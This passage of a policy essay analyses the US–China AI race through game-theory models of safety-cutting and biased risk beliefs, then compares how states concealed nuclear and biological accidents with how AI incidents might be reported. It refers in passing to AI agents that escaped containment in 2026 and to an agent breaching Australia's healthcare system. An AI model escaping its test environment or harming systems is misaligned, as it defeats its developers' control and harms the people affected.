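- It had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case its AI is now slightly more dangerous. This costs it ε/n.

The teams keep cutting until the gain equals the loss, which happens when

s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice. Safety falls when there are more teams or more enmity. It rises with µ, because when skill matters more, a team gains less by skimping on precautions.

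Armstrong and his co-authors also worked out what happens when teams know their own capability, and when they know everyone's. With µ set at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% | 83% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% | 83% |

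Knowing more about each team's capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that finds out it is weak has to take risks to have a chance of winning. When everyone's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, but it can't be very careful if the next team is close behind. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, because if it took any more precautions, the second team would find it worthwhile to take risks to overtake it. Amodei's rule that American companies should slow down only as much as their lead allows follows similar logic.

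In this model, the harmful information is about capability, not about how carefully a rival works, though a report of an escaped agent could reveal both. Secrecy can also do harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a newer model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and don't race if it is high, but hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace, presumably because neither can see whether the other is cheating.

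In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, all the teams know that a team with safety level s has a 1 − s chance of causing a disaster, and that this applies equally to themselves and their rivals. They cut precautions because of the competition, not because they misjudge the danger.

### Adding the bias

Suppose two states are racing and neither minds who wins. Each wants only to avoid a loss of control, whether by itself or by its rival. In the earlier model, unbiased teams with no enmity would take every precaution.

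The numbers here are only illustrative. If both states hurry, each has a 50 per cent chance of being first. If one slows down alone, its chance falls to 20 per cent. The true risk of losing control is 20 per cent if the winner hurried and 10 per cent if it was careful. The total risk is then

hurrying: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 20% = 20%

slowing alone: 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 20% = 18%

Slowing alone is slightly safer, even though the rival will probably win. If both slowed down, the risk would be 10 per cent.

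But suppose that each state believes its own risk is only 5 per cent if it hurries and 2 per cent if it is careful, and that the rival's is 40 per cent. Each then calculates

hurrying: 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 40% = 22.5%

slowing alone: 0.2 × 2% + 0.8 × 40% = 32.4%

Concern for safety now gives these states a reason to go faster. They slightly overestimate the danger in a race, so they are not complacent about AI, but they are wrong about where most of that danger comes from.

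Either mistake is enough by itself to reverse the answer:

| What the state believes | Risk if it hurries | Risk if it slows alone | Apparently safer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The truth about both | 20% | 18% | Slowing |
| Its own AI is safer than it is | 12.5% | 16.4% | Hurrying |
| The rival's AI is more dangerous than it is | 30% | 34% | Hurrying |
| Both mistakes | 22.5% | 32.4% | Hurrying |

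A government could hurry because it overrates its own control over AI, even if it judges its rival fairly. An enemy image of the rival could also make it hurry, even if it knows its own weaknesses.

If a state really had a 5 per cent risk and its rival a 40 per cent risk, the state would make the world safer by winning. Critics therefore have to show that the numbers are wrong, not just that the argument is convenient. There is some evidence against the numbers in the public record. Chinese companies have weaker guardrails, but guardrails mainly affect misuse, and American companies have the worse public record of letting agents escape. Neither fact supports a gap as wide as 5 per cent against 40. And if both states believe that they are the safer one, at least one of them is hurrying by mistake.

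The bias also changes what a state wants from an agreement. If both sides slowed down, the true risk would halve, from 20 to 10 per cent. But a state that thinks the rival's risk would stay at 40 per cent even if the rival slowed down would expect the total to fall only from 22.5 to 21 per cent, which is hardly worth negotiating for. It should be much more interested in making the rival safer. If better methods cut the rival's risk from 40 to 20 per cent, the state would expect the total to fall to 12.5 per cent, even if neither side slowed down. Someone who thinks Chinese laboratories are reckless therefore has a strong reason to teach them how to contain their agents.

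The example leaves out how the rival might react. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) warn that if Beijing sees American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, it may cut corners on safety or even go to war. A state that hurries because its rival is careless could therefore make the rival more careless, which is a version of the spiral model. The example also assumes that only the winner's AI can escape, but the agents that escaped in 2026 did so long before anyone had won.

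### What people do in a small race

There is little experimental evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up participants and had them choose in each round between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate reward, but each one raised the chance that the player would suffer a setback after winning or tying. The maximum chance was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

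The researchers had predicted that players would be more careful when the maximum was higher. But players facing a maximum of 90 per cent chose unsafe development about as often as those facing 60 per cent, and players' general taste for risk didn't predict their choices either. When the researchers looked for other patterns, they found that players were more likely to choose unsafe development just after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead.

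These patterns are tentative. The researchers looked for them only after their planned tests had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version of the main analysis but not in another. The setback also hurt only the player who had taken the risks, so nobody had to fear an opponent's accident. The results suggest that people copy a rival's haste, but the experiment didn't test whether they hurry because they think the rival is careless. To test that, the researchers would need to make the disaster hit both players and ask each one how risky the other's choices were.

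### The argument against slowing down

In September 2026, Trump resisted calls to slow AI development and said that slowing down would help China catch up, according to SecurityWeek's *US Proposes AI Incident Alert System in Talks With China, Bessent Says* (2026). Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" This is mainly a fear of being overtaken, and it doesn't depend on Chinese developers being careless.

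Someone could also agree with Trump because they think loss of control is unlikely anywhere. In the example, if the risk is close to zero for both states, slowing down gives up a lead and gains almost no safety. Some of his advisers seem to lean this way. Sriram Krishnan, who advises the White House on AI, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. It's harder to say this of Trump himself, who in January 2025 talked about AI becoming "the rabbit that gets away". Brundage and Werner read the remark as a sign that he understands the danger of losing control.

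Bessent has come closer to the reasoning in the example. In a post on X in the spring of 2026, he wrote that "the real threat to AI safety" was letting any country other than the United States set the global standard. On this view, American leadership is a safety measure. He later made a similar claim, that leading laboratories are the country's best defence.

Politicians and companies also use the race with China to argue against safety rules. Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies safety-test their most powerful models before releasing them. According to Transformer, a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". A year later the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state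 AI regulation, but it did not become law. Supporters said the country needed the ban to win the race.

Abiri argues that this reasoning depends on three assumptions, all of which he rejects: that a lead gained by dropping rules will last, that the rules slow companies down, and that going faster makes the country safer overall. He points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in 13 months, so a country could give up its safety rules permanently for a few months' advantage.

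His argument that regulation often speeds up innovation is weaker, because much of the research on this concerns environmental rules, and cleaner cars are a poor guide to AI. But safety rules can be worth having even if they don't speed anyone up. In the example, if a precaution cuts the biased state's own risk from 5 to 2 per cent, even that state should accept it as long as its chance of being first, initially 50 per cent, stays above about 46 per cent. A government that rejects even a two-week delay for safety tests, like the one Z.ai had with GLM-5.3, must believe either that it would lose a large part of its lead or that the tests would achieve very little.

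### Slowing down with chip controls

Amodei wants to slow AI down and keep advanced chips from China. Someone who holds the beliefs in the example can consistently ask for both, because chip controls make it less likely that a delay will let the rival win the race. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, also wants to hold rivals back, but for the sake of speed. Rendall and colleagues quote his August 2026 call for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

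Whether the combination makes the world safer depends partly on how the controls affect China. They gain time if they only delay Chinese AI, but if they convince Beijing that Washington wants to keep China weak, Chinese developers may hurry with whatever chips they have. There is already some sign that American talk of a race weakens caution in China. The Trump administration's 2025 plan opens by saying that the United States is racing for global dominance in AI. Samm Sacks, an American researcher, told Transformer that when the plan came out, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

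In *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay in the Cairo Review, Paul Triolo thinks the greatest danger may be that one government believes the other is pulling ahead, whether or not it is. Taiwan makes the most advanced AI chips, so if Beijing thought American companies were about to use them to build general AI, it might take action against the island that it otherwise would not. Triolo also points out that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

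Amodei's change of position is not necessarily opportunism. In 2017 there was still a chance of avoiding a race, and someone who opposed starting one may reasonably want to win it once it has started. But he now runs Anthropic, which didn't exist in 2017 and which stands to gain from restrictions on China.

### Belief or pretext?

Perhaps few people in Washington reason as the example describes. Companies could be using the talk of a dangerous China as a pretext to win contracts and avoid rules, and government agencies could be using it to get bigger budgets.

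The fullest case for this comes from *When the chips are down*, an April 2026 paper by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and three colleagues. One of them wrote the Transformer article, which is largely based on the paper, so the two are not independent sources. They trace how the technology industry has used the race with China to ask for many different things:

- In 2018 Zuckerberg was facing the Senate over the misuse of Facebook users' data. He warned that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors.
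- In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper advertisement that America must win "the AI war". His company had won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022.
- In its advice on the 2025 plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.
- A political fund launched by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz raised more than $100 million to support candidates in favour of AI and oppose policies that would help China overtake.

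The Pentagon's requests for AI funding more than doubled between 2021 and 2024, to $1.8 billion, though we would expect this increase whether officials were frightened or opportunistic.

According to The New Yorker, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was "just being used as a sales pitch". That is one official's opinion, but unlike most critics of the industry, the official could compare the claim with American intelligence.

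AI companies also disagree about how to win the race. Nvidia, which sells chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world and that export controls are misguided. Anthropic, which sells no chips and competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter controls. Each company's plan for beating China suits its business, so I suspect that commercial interest shapes at least the policies companies propose, if not their fear of China.

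The pretext explanation fits the Biden administration less well. In January 2025, its senior officials anonymously told Axios that they had calculated every move to keep China from winning in AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the reporters as finding them "unusually blunt in private". Officials who speak to reporters expect to be quoted, so this is weaker evidence than a private memo. But the administration also acted on the fear in 2022 by restricting chip exports, which hurt large American companies. Triolo, who thinks the policy was a mistake, traces part of it to researchers who wanted to limit computing power to keep anyone from misusing AI. They narrowed their attention to China only around 2021 and 2022. Because these researchers feared AI before they feared China, they are unlikely to have invented the danger to help a company.

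The Trump administration's beliefs are harder to infer. In April 2025 it banned sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip for running AI models, but in August it dropped the ban in return for 15 per cent of the revenue, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). A government convinced that Chinese AI was a grave danger would be unlikely to make that deal, but David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, argued that it was better for Chinese AI to depend on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. He may have been mistaken, but his argument would explain how the administration could sincerely fear Chinese AI and still allow the sales.

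The same campaign can also include people who sincerely hold the belief and people who use it as a pretext. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses the Senate's hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024. Industry witnesses linked American values to developing AI without heavy regulation, and several senators then took up the idea. A senator with nothing to sell can sincerely believe a story that a company told for profit. The company's executives may believe it too, since people easily accept ideas that profit them. Transformer accepts that some of the people who promote the race are "true believers with legitimate concerns".

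### Evidence that would separate them

Company emails and board minutes would be the best evidence of whether executives believed their own warnings about Chinese AI, because they could have given the same public speeches either way. If they warned the Senate about Chinese AI but told each other that it was years behind or no threat, the warnings were a pretext. Congress and the courts can sometimes force companies to hand over such records.

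It also matters whether people stand by the argument when it goes against their interests. A company that thinks the race justifies export controls should also accept strict security rules for its own models, because a stolen model helps China as surely as an exported chip does. If it wants only the controls, there is reason to suspect that it raises the threat from China only when doing so suits it.

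Offers of help would be especially informative about whether a state sincerely thinks its rival is reckless, because in the example such a state expects to gain a great deal by making the rival safer. Washington's September 2026 proposal of an alert system for AI incidents is modest evidence of sincerity, since an official who used Chinese recklessness only as an excuse would have had little reason to want warnings about it. Triolo suggests inviting Chinese companies into the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body in which American developers discuss safety. American companies might have a sincere reason to refuse, since some safety methods also make models more useful. They would have less excuse for refusing to share methods that only keep an agent inside its test environment.

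Officials' reactions to new evidence are harder to interpret. Suppose joint tests showed that Chinese laboratories contain their AI agents as well as American laboratories do. An open-minded official who had wanted to hurry because Chinese laboratories seemed careless would see less need for speed. An official who had used that carelessness as a pretext would find another reason to hurry, but so would a sincere official with a rigid image of China as an enemy.

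## Why do states hide accidents with dangerous technology?

An alert system for AI incidents would depend on governments reporting their own accidents, and they often have strong reasons not to. An admission damages a state's reputation and can end the careers of the people in charge. It may show a rival what the state can build. If the programme is illegal, admitting the accident also reveals the programme. An admission also supports the rival's existing claim that the government can't be trusted with dangerous technology.

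A government that successfully hides an accident avoids all these costs. But if the secret comes out, it has to answer for the lie as well as the accident. Let A be the cost of admitting the accident at once, C the cost if others expose it later, and d the chance that they do. Hiding it looks cheaper when

d × C < A

If exposure would do a government three times as much damage as an admission, and it considers only the harm to itself, it will hide any accident with less than a one-in-three chance of coming out. The officials who decide may take a greater risk of exposure, because if the secret lasts 20 years, their successors will have to explain it.

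### Bad meat in Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million in the Urals, began to die of anthrax. The authorities blamed infected meat. They burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, shot stray dogs and put up posters warning people about sick animals. They also handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, which made sense whatever the cause. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

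The city also had Compound 19, a military microbiology facility. The Soviet Union had ratified the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling germ weapons. If the anthrax came from a weapons programme at the compound, an honest explanation would have exposed a serious breach of the treaty.

Rumours reached a Russian émigré newspaper in Frankfurt that autumn, and by early 1980 it was reporting a thousand deaths. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) recounts that American analysts then re-examined satellite images from the previous spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. In March 1980 the Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* (1980) blamed an accident at the facility.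 The committee treated Soviet silence as part of the evidence, because Moscow usually announced natural epidemics. The State Department agreed that the accident involved biological weapons stocks, but thought there was too little evidence of current production.

Washington raised the matter with Moscow on 17 March, while the treaty's members were reviewing it in Geneva. A State Department spokesman also spoke publicly of "disturbing indications" of a breach, according to Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* The Soviet foreign ministry replied three days later, calling the outbreak ordinary and natural and blaming meat sold without proper veterinary checks, according to the translation in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980). The ministry also suggested that someone was using an invented pretext to "cast a shadow" on the treaty.

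The meat story convinced some independent experts. The CIA had asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, to examine its evidence, and he doubted the American explanation. Anthrax was common among animals in the region, and vets had reported animal deaths before doctors reported human ones. American intelligence had also accused Soviet allies of using a toxin called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and investigators, including Meselson, eventually found no good support for that charge. In 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States and described 96 cases, 79 intestinal and 17 of the skin. Meselson called their explanation "completely plausible".

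Boris Yeltsin was the Communist Party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological weapons installation. In May he said publicly that the KGB had admitted military work was the cause. Meselson's team could finally visit the city that June.

With the hospital records gone, the team worked from a list of families due compensation, gravestones, pathologists' notes and interviews with relatives. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died. Their case for an airborne release has four main parts:

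- They knew the home and workplace of 66 of the 77 patients. Sixty of these had probably been in a narrow zone, about 4 kilometres long, that ran from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city.
- Livestock died of anthrax in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.
- The wind blew along that line for most of Monday 2 April. It rarely did so during the rest of the month.
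- Five patients lived and worked elsewhere but had attended army reserve classes near the compound that week, starting on the Monday. The first people and animals fell ill two or three days later.

Infected meat could hardly have produced a pattern that followed one day's wind. The researchers estimated that the compound had released between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores, though American weapons experts thought it must have released pounds. People from the Soviet programme later said that maintenance staff had failed to replace a filter.

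American intelligence was therefore right about the accident but wrong about some details. Analysts thought the later victims must have eaten contaminated meat, because people went on dying for nearly two months. They didn't know that inhaled anthrax could take so long to make someone ill. In the data of Meselson and colleagues, the longest delay between exposure and illness in a fatal case was 43 days.

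Yeltsin's admission did not settle the matter inside Russia. In 1998 Valentin Yevstigneyev, a general in the defence ministry, told an interviewer that he had used a computer to compare three explanations: a fault at the institute, a natural epidemic, and sabotage meant to discredit the institute. He said sabotage had scored highest.

### Thirty-two years of silence about Kyshtym

On 29 September 1957 a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret plutonium plant near the town of Kyshtym in the southern Urals. *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) quotes a scientific reconstruction by Akleyev and colleagues, based on Soviet documents, in which the tank's cooling failed, the water boiled away, and the dry nitrate salts heated to at least 330°C and exploded. About 90 per cent of the radioactivity fell within 5 kilometres, but the wind carried the rest far to the north-east.

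The regional press speculated that the strange colours in the sky were polar lights, as Thomas Rabl recounts in a 2012 article for the Environment & Society Portal. The authorities then made peasants slaughter their animals, and emptied and demolished more than 20 villages, without an official explanation. Moscow first admitted the explosion in June 1989, three years after Chernobyl. The official news agency said the accident had stayed secret for so long because the plant was military, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*.

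The wider world had heard about the explosion 13 years earlier, almost by chance. Zhores Medvedev, an exiled Soviet biologist, mentioned it in *Two decades of dissidence* (1976), a New Scientist article about dissident scientists, as one reason Soviet physicists had lost patience with their government. He dated it to 1958, a year late, and wrote that hundreds had died, which was probably an exaggeration. Akleyev and colleagues later attributed 27 of 1,426 cancer cases among the exposed population to the accident.

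Sir John Hill, the chairman of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority, called Medvedev's story "rubbish" and "a figment of the imagination", according to Patterson's (1979) review of Medvedev's later book. To defend himself, Medvedev searched Soviet journals for studies of radioactive lakes and forests. The studies described the contamination as experimental and did not give its location. But the plants and animals they listed pointed to the Urals, and no responsible scientist would have contaminated so large an area so heavily for an experiment.

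American nuclear scientists were not convinced either. W. Stratton and colleagues argued in Science in 1979 that waste gives off heat at a predictable rate, so engineers could design a very reliable way to remove it. They were right about the engineering, but they assumed that somebody would maintain the cooling system. Soran and Stillman, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, assumed nearly the opposite in *An Analysis of the Alleged Kyshtym Disaster* (1982). They blamed the contamination on years of "Soviet carelessness" and thought a series of fairly minor incidents was more likely than a disaster.

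They were right that the plant was careless, since it had released radioactive water into a river for years. But carelessness did not rule out an explosion, and probably made one more likely. They also avoided an awkward question about their own country by attributing the damage to Soviet habits, because the United States kept similar waste in underground tanks at Hanford, Washington. They acknowledged that Medvedev's claims mattered greatly for American waste disposal, and they had written the report at the Department of Energy's request. This doesn't prove that they shaded their findings, because they had no access to Soviet records.

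### What did the CIA know?

By May 1958, the CIA had heard that Soviet visitors and staff at the Brussels world's fair were independently saying that an accidental atomic explosion had happened that spring. According to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*, an American campaign group obtained the CIA's report of these claims and 13 other reports in 1977, but the agency withheld 15 more, mainly on grounds of national security.

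Rabl argues that the CIA had a clear picture of the accident by 1960 and kept quiet to protect America's young nuclear industry and avoid questions about Hanford. The CIA's *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a memo to the agency's director, supports part of this. It advises against publishing an account of the accident, citing the "intense debate" in the United States about nuclear safety and waste and the risk that the agency would get caught in the middle.

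But the memo also suggests that the CIA did not clearly understand what had happened. It calls an explosion of stored waste "a scientifically incredible event" and seems to favor a reactor accident as the explanation. The public correction of Medvedev that it rejects would probably have been wrong. The CIA knew for about 20 years that something had happened at Kyshtym, and by 1978 it had a domestic reason to say little, but it is much less certain that the agency was hiding the true story.

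### American bombs in Spain and Greenland

The United States has also tried to keep its accidents quiet. On 17 January 1966, a US B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares, a village on the Spanish coast, and four hydrogen bombs fell from it. None produced a nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosives in two went off on impact and scattered plutonium over fields and houses. The third landed largely intact, and the fourth landed in the sea.

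The Air Force soon acknowledged that the bomber had carried nuclear weapons. But the American government did not admit that a bomb was missing until early March, after reporters had watched the Navy search for it for weeks. At the disarmament talks in Geneva, Soviet diplomats used the accident to denounce American bomber flights, much as American diplomats would use Sverdlovsk there in 1980. After the Navy recovered the bomb in April, the Americans showed it to the press to prove they had it.

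Two years later, on 21 January 1968, another B-52 with four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American base in Greenland. The Pentagon disclosed the crash and the weapons almost at once, but the American and Danish governments, both democracies, had a reason to keep a more embarrassing secret. Greenland belonged to Denmark, which publicly refused to have nuclear weapons on its territory. In 1957, however, the Danish prime minister had privately let Washington understand that he would not object to them in Greenland, and the Americans had stored some at Thule until 1965. The Danish public learned this only in 1995.

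The United States kept the missing bomb secret for about six weeks, compared with 32 years of Soviet secrecy about Kyshtym. The difference is partly because American reporters could publish what they saw, even though Spain was a dictatorship. A naval search off a foreign beach was also much harder to hide than a contaminated valley in a closed region. In the formula, openness and an exposed location both raise d.

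### Near accidents that stay inside the organisation

Governments can fail to learn about an accident even when nobody at the top wants to hide it. The political scientist Scott Sagan studied this in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using declassified records and interviews about the American nuclear forces. One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure, probably a bear, climbing the fence. He shot at it and raised the alarm for sabotage. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, faulty wiring instead set off the alarm ordering nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed war had begun, but an officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights.

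Sagan compared two theories of dangerous organisations. According to the more hopeful one, they can become very safe through backup systems, training and learning from mistakes. Sagan thought the evidence better fitted the other theory, which builds on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on "normal accidents". It predicts that complicated systems will sometimes fail in ways nobody foresaw, and that the people who run them will learn less than they should. The causes of a near accident are often unclear, so each office can favour the version that protects it. Staff who saw what happened may not report it, because they expect blame. Secrecy then prevents other units from using the reports that do exist.

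The Thule accident shows how a safety measure can create a danger. The bomber had been circling to check that a Soviet attack had not destroyed the base's early-warning radar. Sagan pointed out that if the plane had crashed into the base instead of the ice, American commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same time, as they would in an attack.

No American nuclear weapon has ever produced an accidental nuclear explosion, which supports the more hopeful theory. Sagan replies that luck helped. But even if he underrates the safety of American forces, his cases show that a government's confidence in its own record may be misplaced, because subordinates choose which accidents to report to its leaders.

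### What the rival sees

When an accident happens in their own country, officials usually learn who made the mistake, how the staff responded and what they have changed since. They learn about a rival's accidents from exiles, satellites or drifting radioactivity, often after the rival has denied them. So their own country's accidents look to them like bad luck that competent people dealt with, while a rival's look like carelessness that the rival then lied about.

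Successful concealment should make a rival look safer, because outsiders count fewer accidents. But once one accident becomes public, they have to guess how many others were hidden. An official who thinks that one accident in two becomes public will infer about two accidents from a single exposure, while one who thinks that only one in ten does will infer about ten. An official with an enemy image of the rival will probably choose the higher number.

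Silence can then also count against a state. The American committee's inference in 1980 was reasonable, since the Soviet government usually announced natural epidemics. But if a rival treats every silence as a cover-up, a state that has had no accident can do little to show that it hasn't had one.

A government that hides an accident may also blame its rival for it. Soran and Stillman quote a former resident of the Chelyabinsk region, near Kyshtym, who remembered leaves turning brown under a layer of red dust around 1960. The resident also recalled Soviet radio and newspapers accusing the United States of sending poison that fell with the rain. One person's memory of a confused time is weak evidence, but Yevstigneyev showed the same temptation to blame a rival when he offered his sabotage theory six years after Yeltsin's admission.

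Better detection does not always lead a government to admit an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release* describes weather modelling that traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where the Mayak nuclear plant still operates. Russian authorities repeatedly denied that the plant was involved, and no country took responsibility. A government may decide that denying an accident will harm it less than admitting it, even if few foreigners believe the denial.

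### How AI accidents differ

The Soviet state ran both Compound 19 and Mayak, but private companies run most advanced AI agents and keep the records of what those agents do. So the company is the first to decide whether to disclose an accident, and it has to consider customers, investors and lawsuits as well as its country's reputation. Its government may not know about the accident, and could sincerely deny that it happened. A leader can be ignorant even of the state's own accidents. Yeltsin, for example, believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him about Sverdlovsk.

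AI companies also have one less reason to hide an accident. No treaty bans them from building powerful agents, so reporting an escape doesn't usually mean admitting to an illegal programme. That would change if the agent belonged to a secret military project. Companies can have a good reason to delay reporting an accident, because details of an unrepaired software flaw would help other attackers.

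An AI agent's victims may also be in a third country, where the company's government can't keep them quiet. But victims can speak out only if they know what happened, and Australia learned of the breach of its healthcare system from OpenAI.

The number of incidents also makes a policy of concealment harder to sustain. Suppose a country's laboratories hid 30 incidents, each with a 10 per cent chance of coming out independently of the others. The chance that all 30 would stay secret is

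0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

or about 4 per cent. A company that considers each incident separately may still hide every one of them, because a 10 per cent risk looks small each time.

Investigators may have less time to find the truth about an AI accident, however. After 13 years, Meselson's team could still reconstruct a single day in Sverdlovsk from graves, weather records and families' memories, even though the KGB had taken the hospital files. An AI agent leaves traces mainly in computer logs, which companies and their victims may routinely delete within months.

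## Have states learned from a rival's accident or blamed the rival for it?

When a rival's accident becomes public, a government can treat it as evidence about the technology or about the rival. In April 1986, days after a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in the Soviet Union, reporters asked Carl Walske, the president of an American nuclear industry group, whether the same thing could happen at home. He said, "I don't think it's possible in the United States" (Furlow, 1986, *Environmental Groups, Nuclear Industry Joust Over Chernobyl Disaster*, Associated Press). Seven years earlier, Soviet officials had been just as sure that they had nothing to learn from an American accident.

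Cook and Woods named this habit in *Distancing Through Differencing*. People who hear about an accident elsewhere list how the place, staff and circumstances differ from their own, and conclude that it doesn't concern them. Their original case was a chemical fire in the clean room of a large high-technology factory. It started during machine maintenance, and automatic safety systems put it out. People at the factory knew about a similar earlier fire at a plant abroad but had learned little from it, because they thought that plant's equipment and workers were too different from theirs.

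Some differences do matter, and one way to tell which is to ask whether they would have stopped the accident. A newer machine is no protection if workers clean it with the same flammable chemical.

### Three Mile Island, as read in Moscow

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, and a reactor began to lose its cooling water. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Nobody was killed, and the containment building, a thick concrete and steel shell around the reactor, kept in almost all the dangerous material. About 14 curies of radioactive iodine escaped and nearly 11 million stayed inside, according to Associated Press figures taken largely from a presidential commission.

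Communist newspapers usually exploited Western failures, but most said little about the American reactor accident. Motyl and Karatnycky, in *The Soviet Syndrome*, report that the Soviet government's newspaper, Izvestia, gave it 40 words. Bulgaria broadcast two reports, at two in the morning. The Soviet government had a reason to keep quiet. It planned to raise nuclear power's share of Soviet electricity from about 5 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1985, and a frightening story about an American reactor might have made Soviet citizens nervous about their own.

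When the Soviet press did explain the accident, it blamed irresponsible private companies that cared only about profit, according to *The Soviet Nuclear Power Industry*, a 1981 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment. The Soviet Union officially had no private companies, so its press assumed that its planners would keep people safe. But valves can also stick in state-owned plants, and Soviet managers had their own reasons to hurry. After Chernobyl, the Soviet writer Oleinik warned that unrealistic output schedules were especially dangerous with atomic energy, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Soviet Newspaper Blasts Chernobyl Heads*.

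Dick Thornburgh, the governor of Pennsylvania, visited the Soviet Union in November 1979 and tried to share what he had learned about evacuations. By his account, officials dismissed it, telling him that safety was "a solved problem" and that a reactor could safely stand in Red Square. Thornburgh told this story in 1986, when Chernobyl had made it more striking, but Soviet officials had already made similar claims in print. In 1971 Andranik Petrosyants, who ran the state committee on atomic energy, wrote that nuclear power stations could stand inside large cities.

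Yet Soviet engineers were already adding containment buildings to some new reactors. The Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest* credits Three Mile Island with this change, and quotes Julius Goodman, an émigré physicist who had worked on Soviet reactor safety. But Hendrie (1979), the chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), wrote in a July letter that the Soviets had more or less standardised on a 1,000-megawatt design with full American-style containment. The first reactor of that size and type started up in 1980, so its designers must have begun long before the American accident. Three Mile Island may have strengthened the case for containment, but it can't have been the original reason for it.

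The new design did not make older types such as the RBMK, the kind of reactor at Chernobyl, any safer. In May 1983 a KGB officer in Moscow wrote in a memo that it was not practical to fit a containment shell to an RBMK (Samoylov, 1983). He called Chernobyl and two similar plants the most dangerous in use, and somebody underlined the passage. A month later the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, published an article by Semenov, one of its Soviet officials. *Nuclear power in the Soviet Union* told foreign readers that a serious loss of coolant in the same type of reactor was "practically impossible". The Soviet state was less complacent than it looked from abroad, but its worried officials raised their concerns only in secret.

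### Chernobyl

The RBMK had a dangerous design in which graphite blocks slowed the neutrons, keeping the chain reaction going, while water carried off the heat and absorbed some of the neutrons. When the water boiled, the steam absorbed fewer neutrons, so the reaction sped up and made more steam. In a standard American power reactor, water both cools the reactor and slows the neutrons, so the chain reaction dies down if the water is lost.

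On the night of 25 April 1986, the staff of Chernobyl's fourth reactor ran a safety test to find out whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps after an electricity failure, as Nuclear Engineering International explains. The reactor's power fell much too low, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to raise it. When they tried to shut the reactor down, the graphite sections of the returning rods briefly sped up the reaction instead. Explosions destroyed the reactor at 1.23 a.m. on 26 April.

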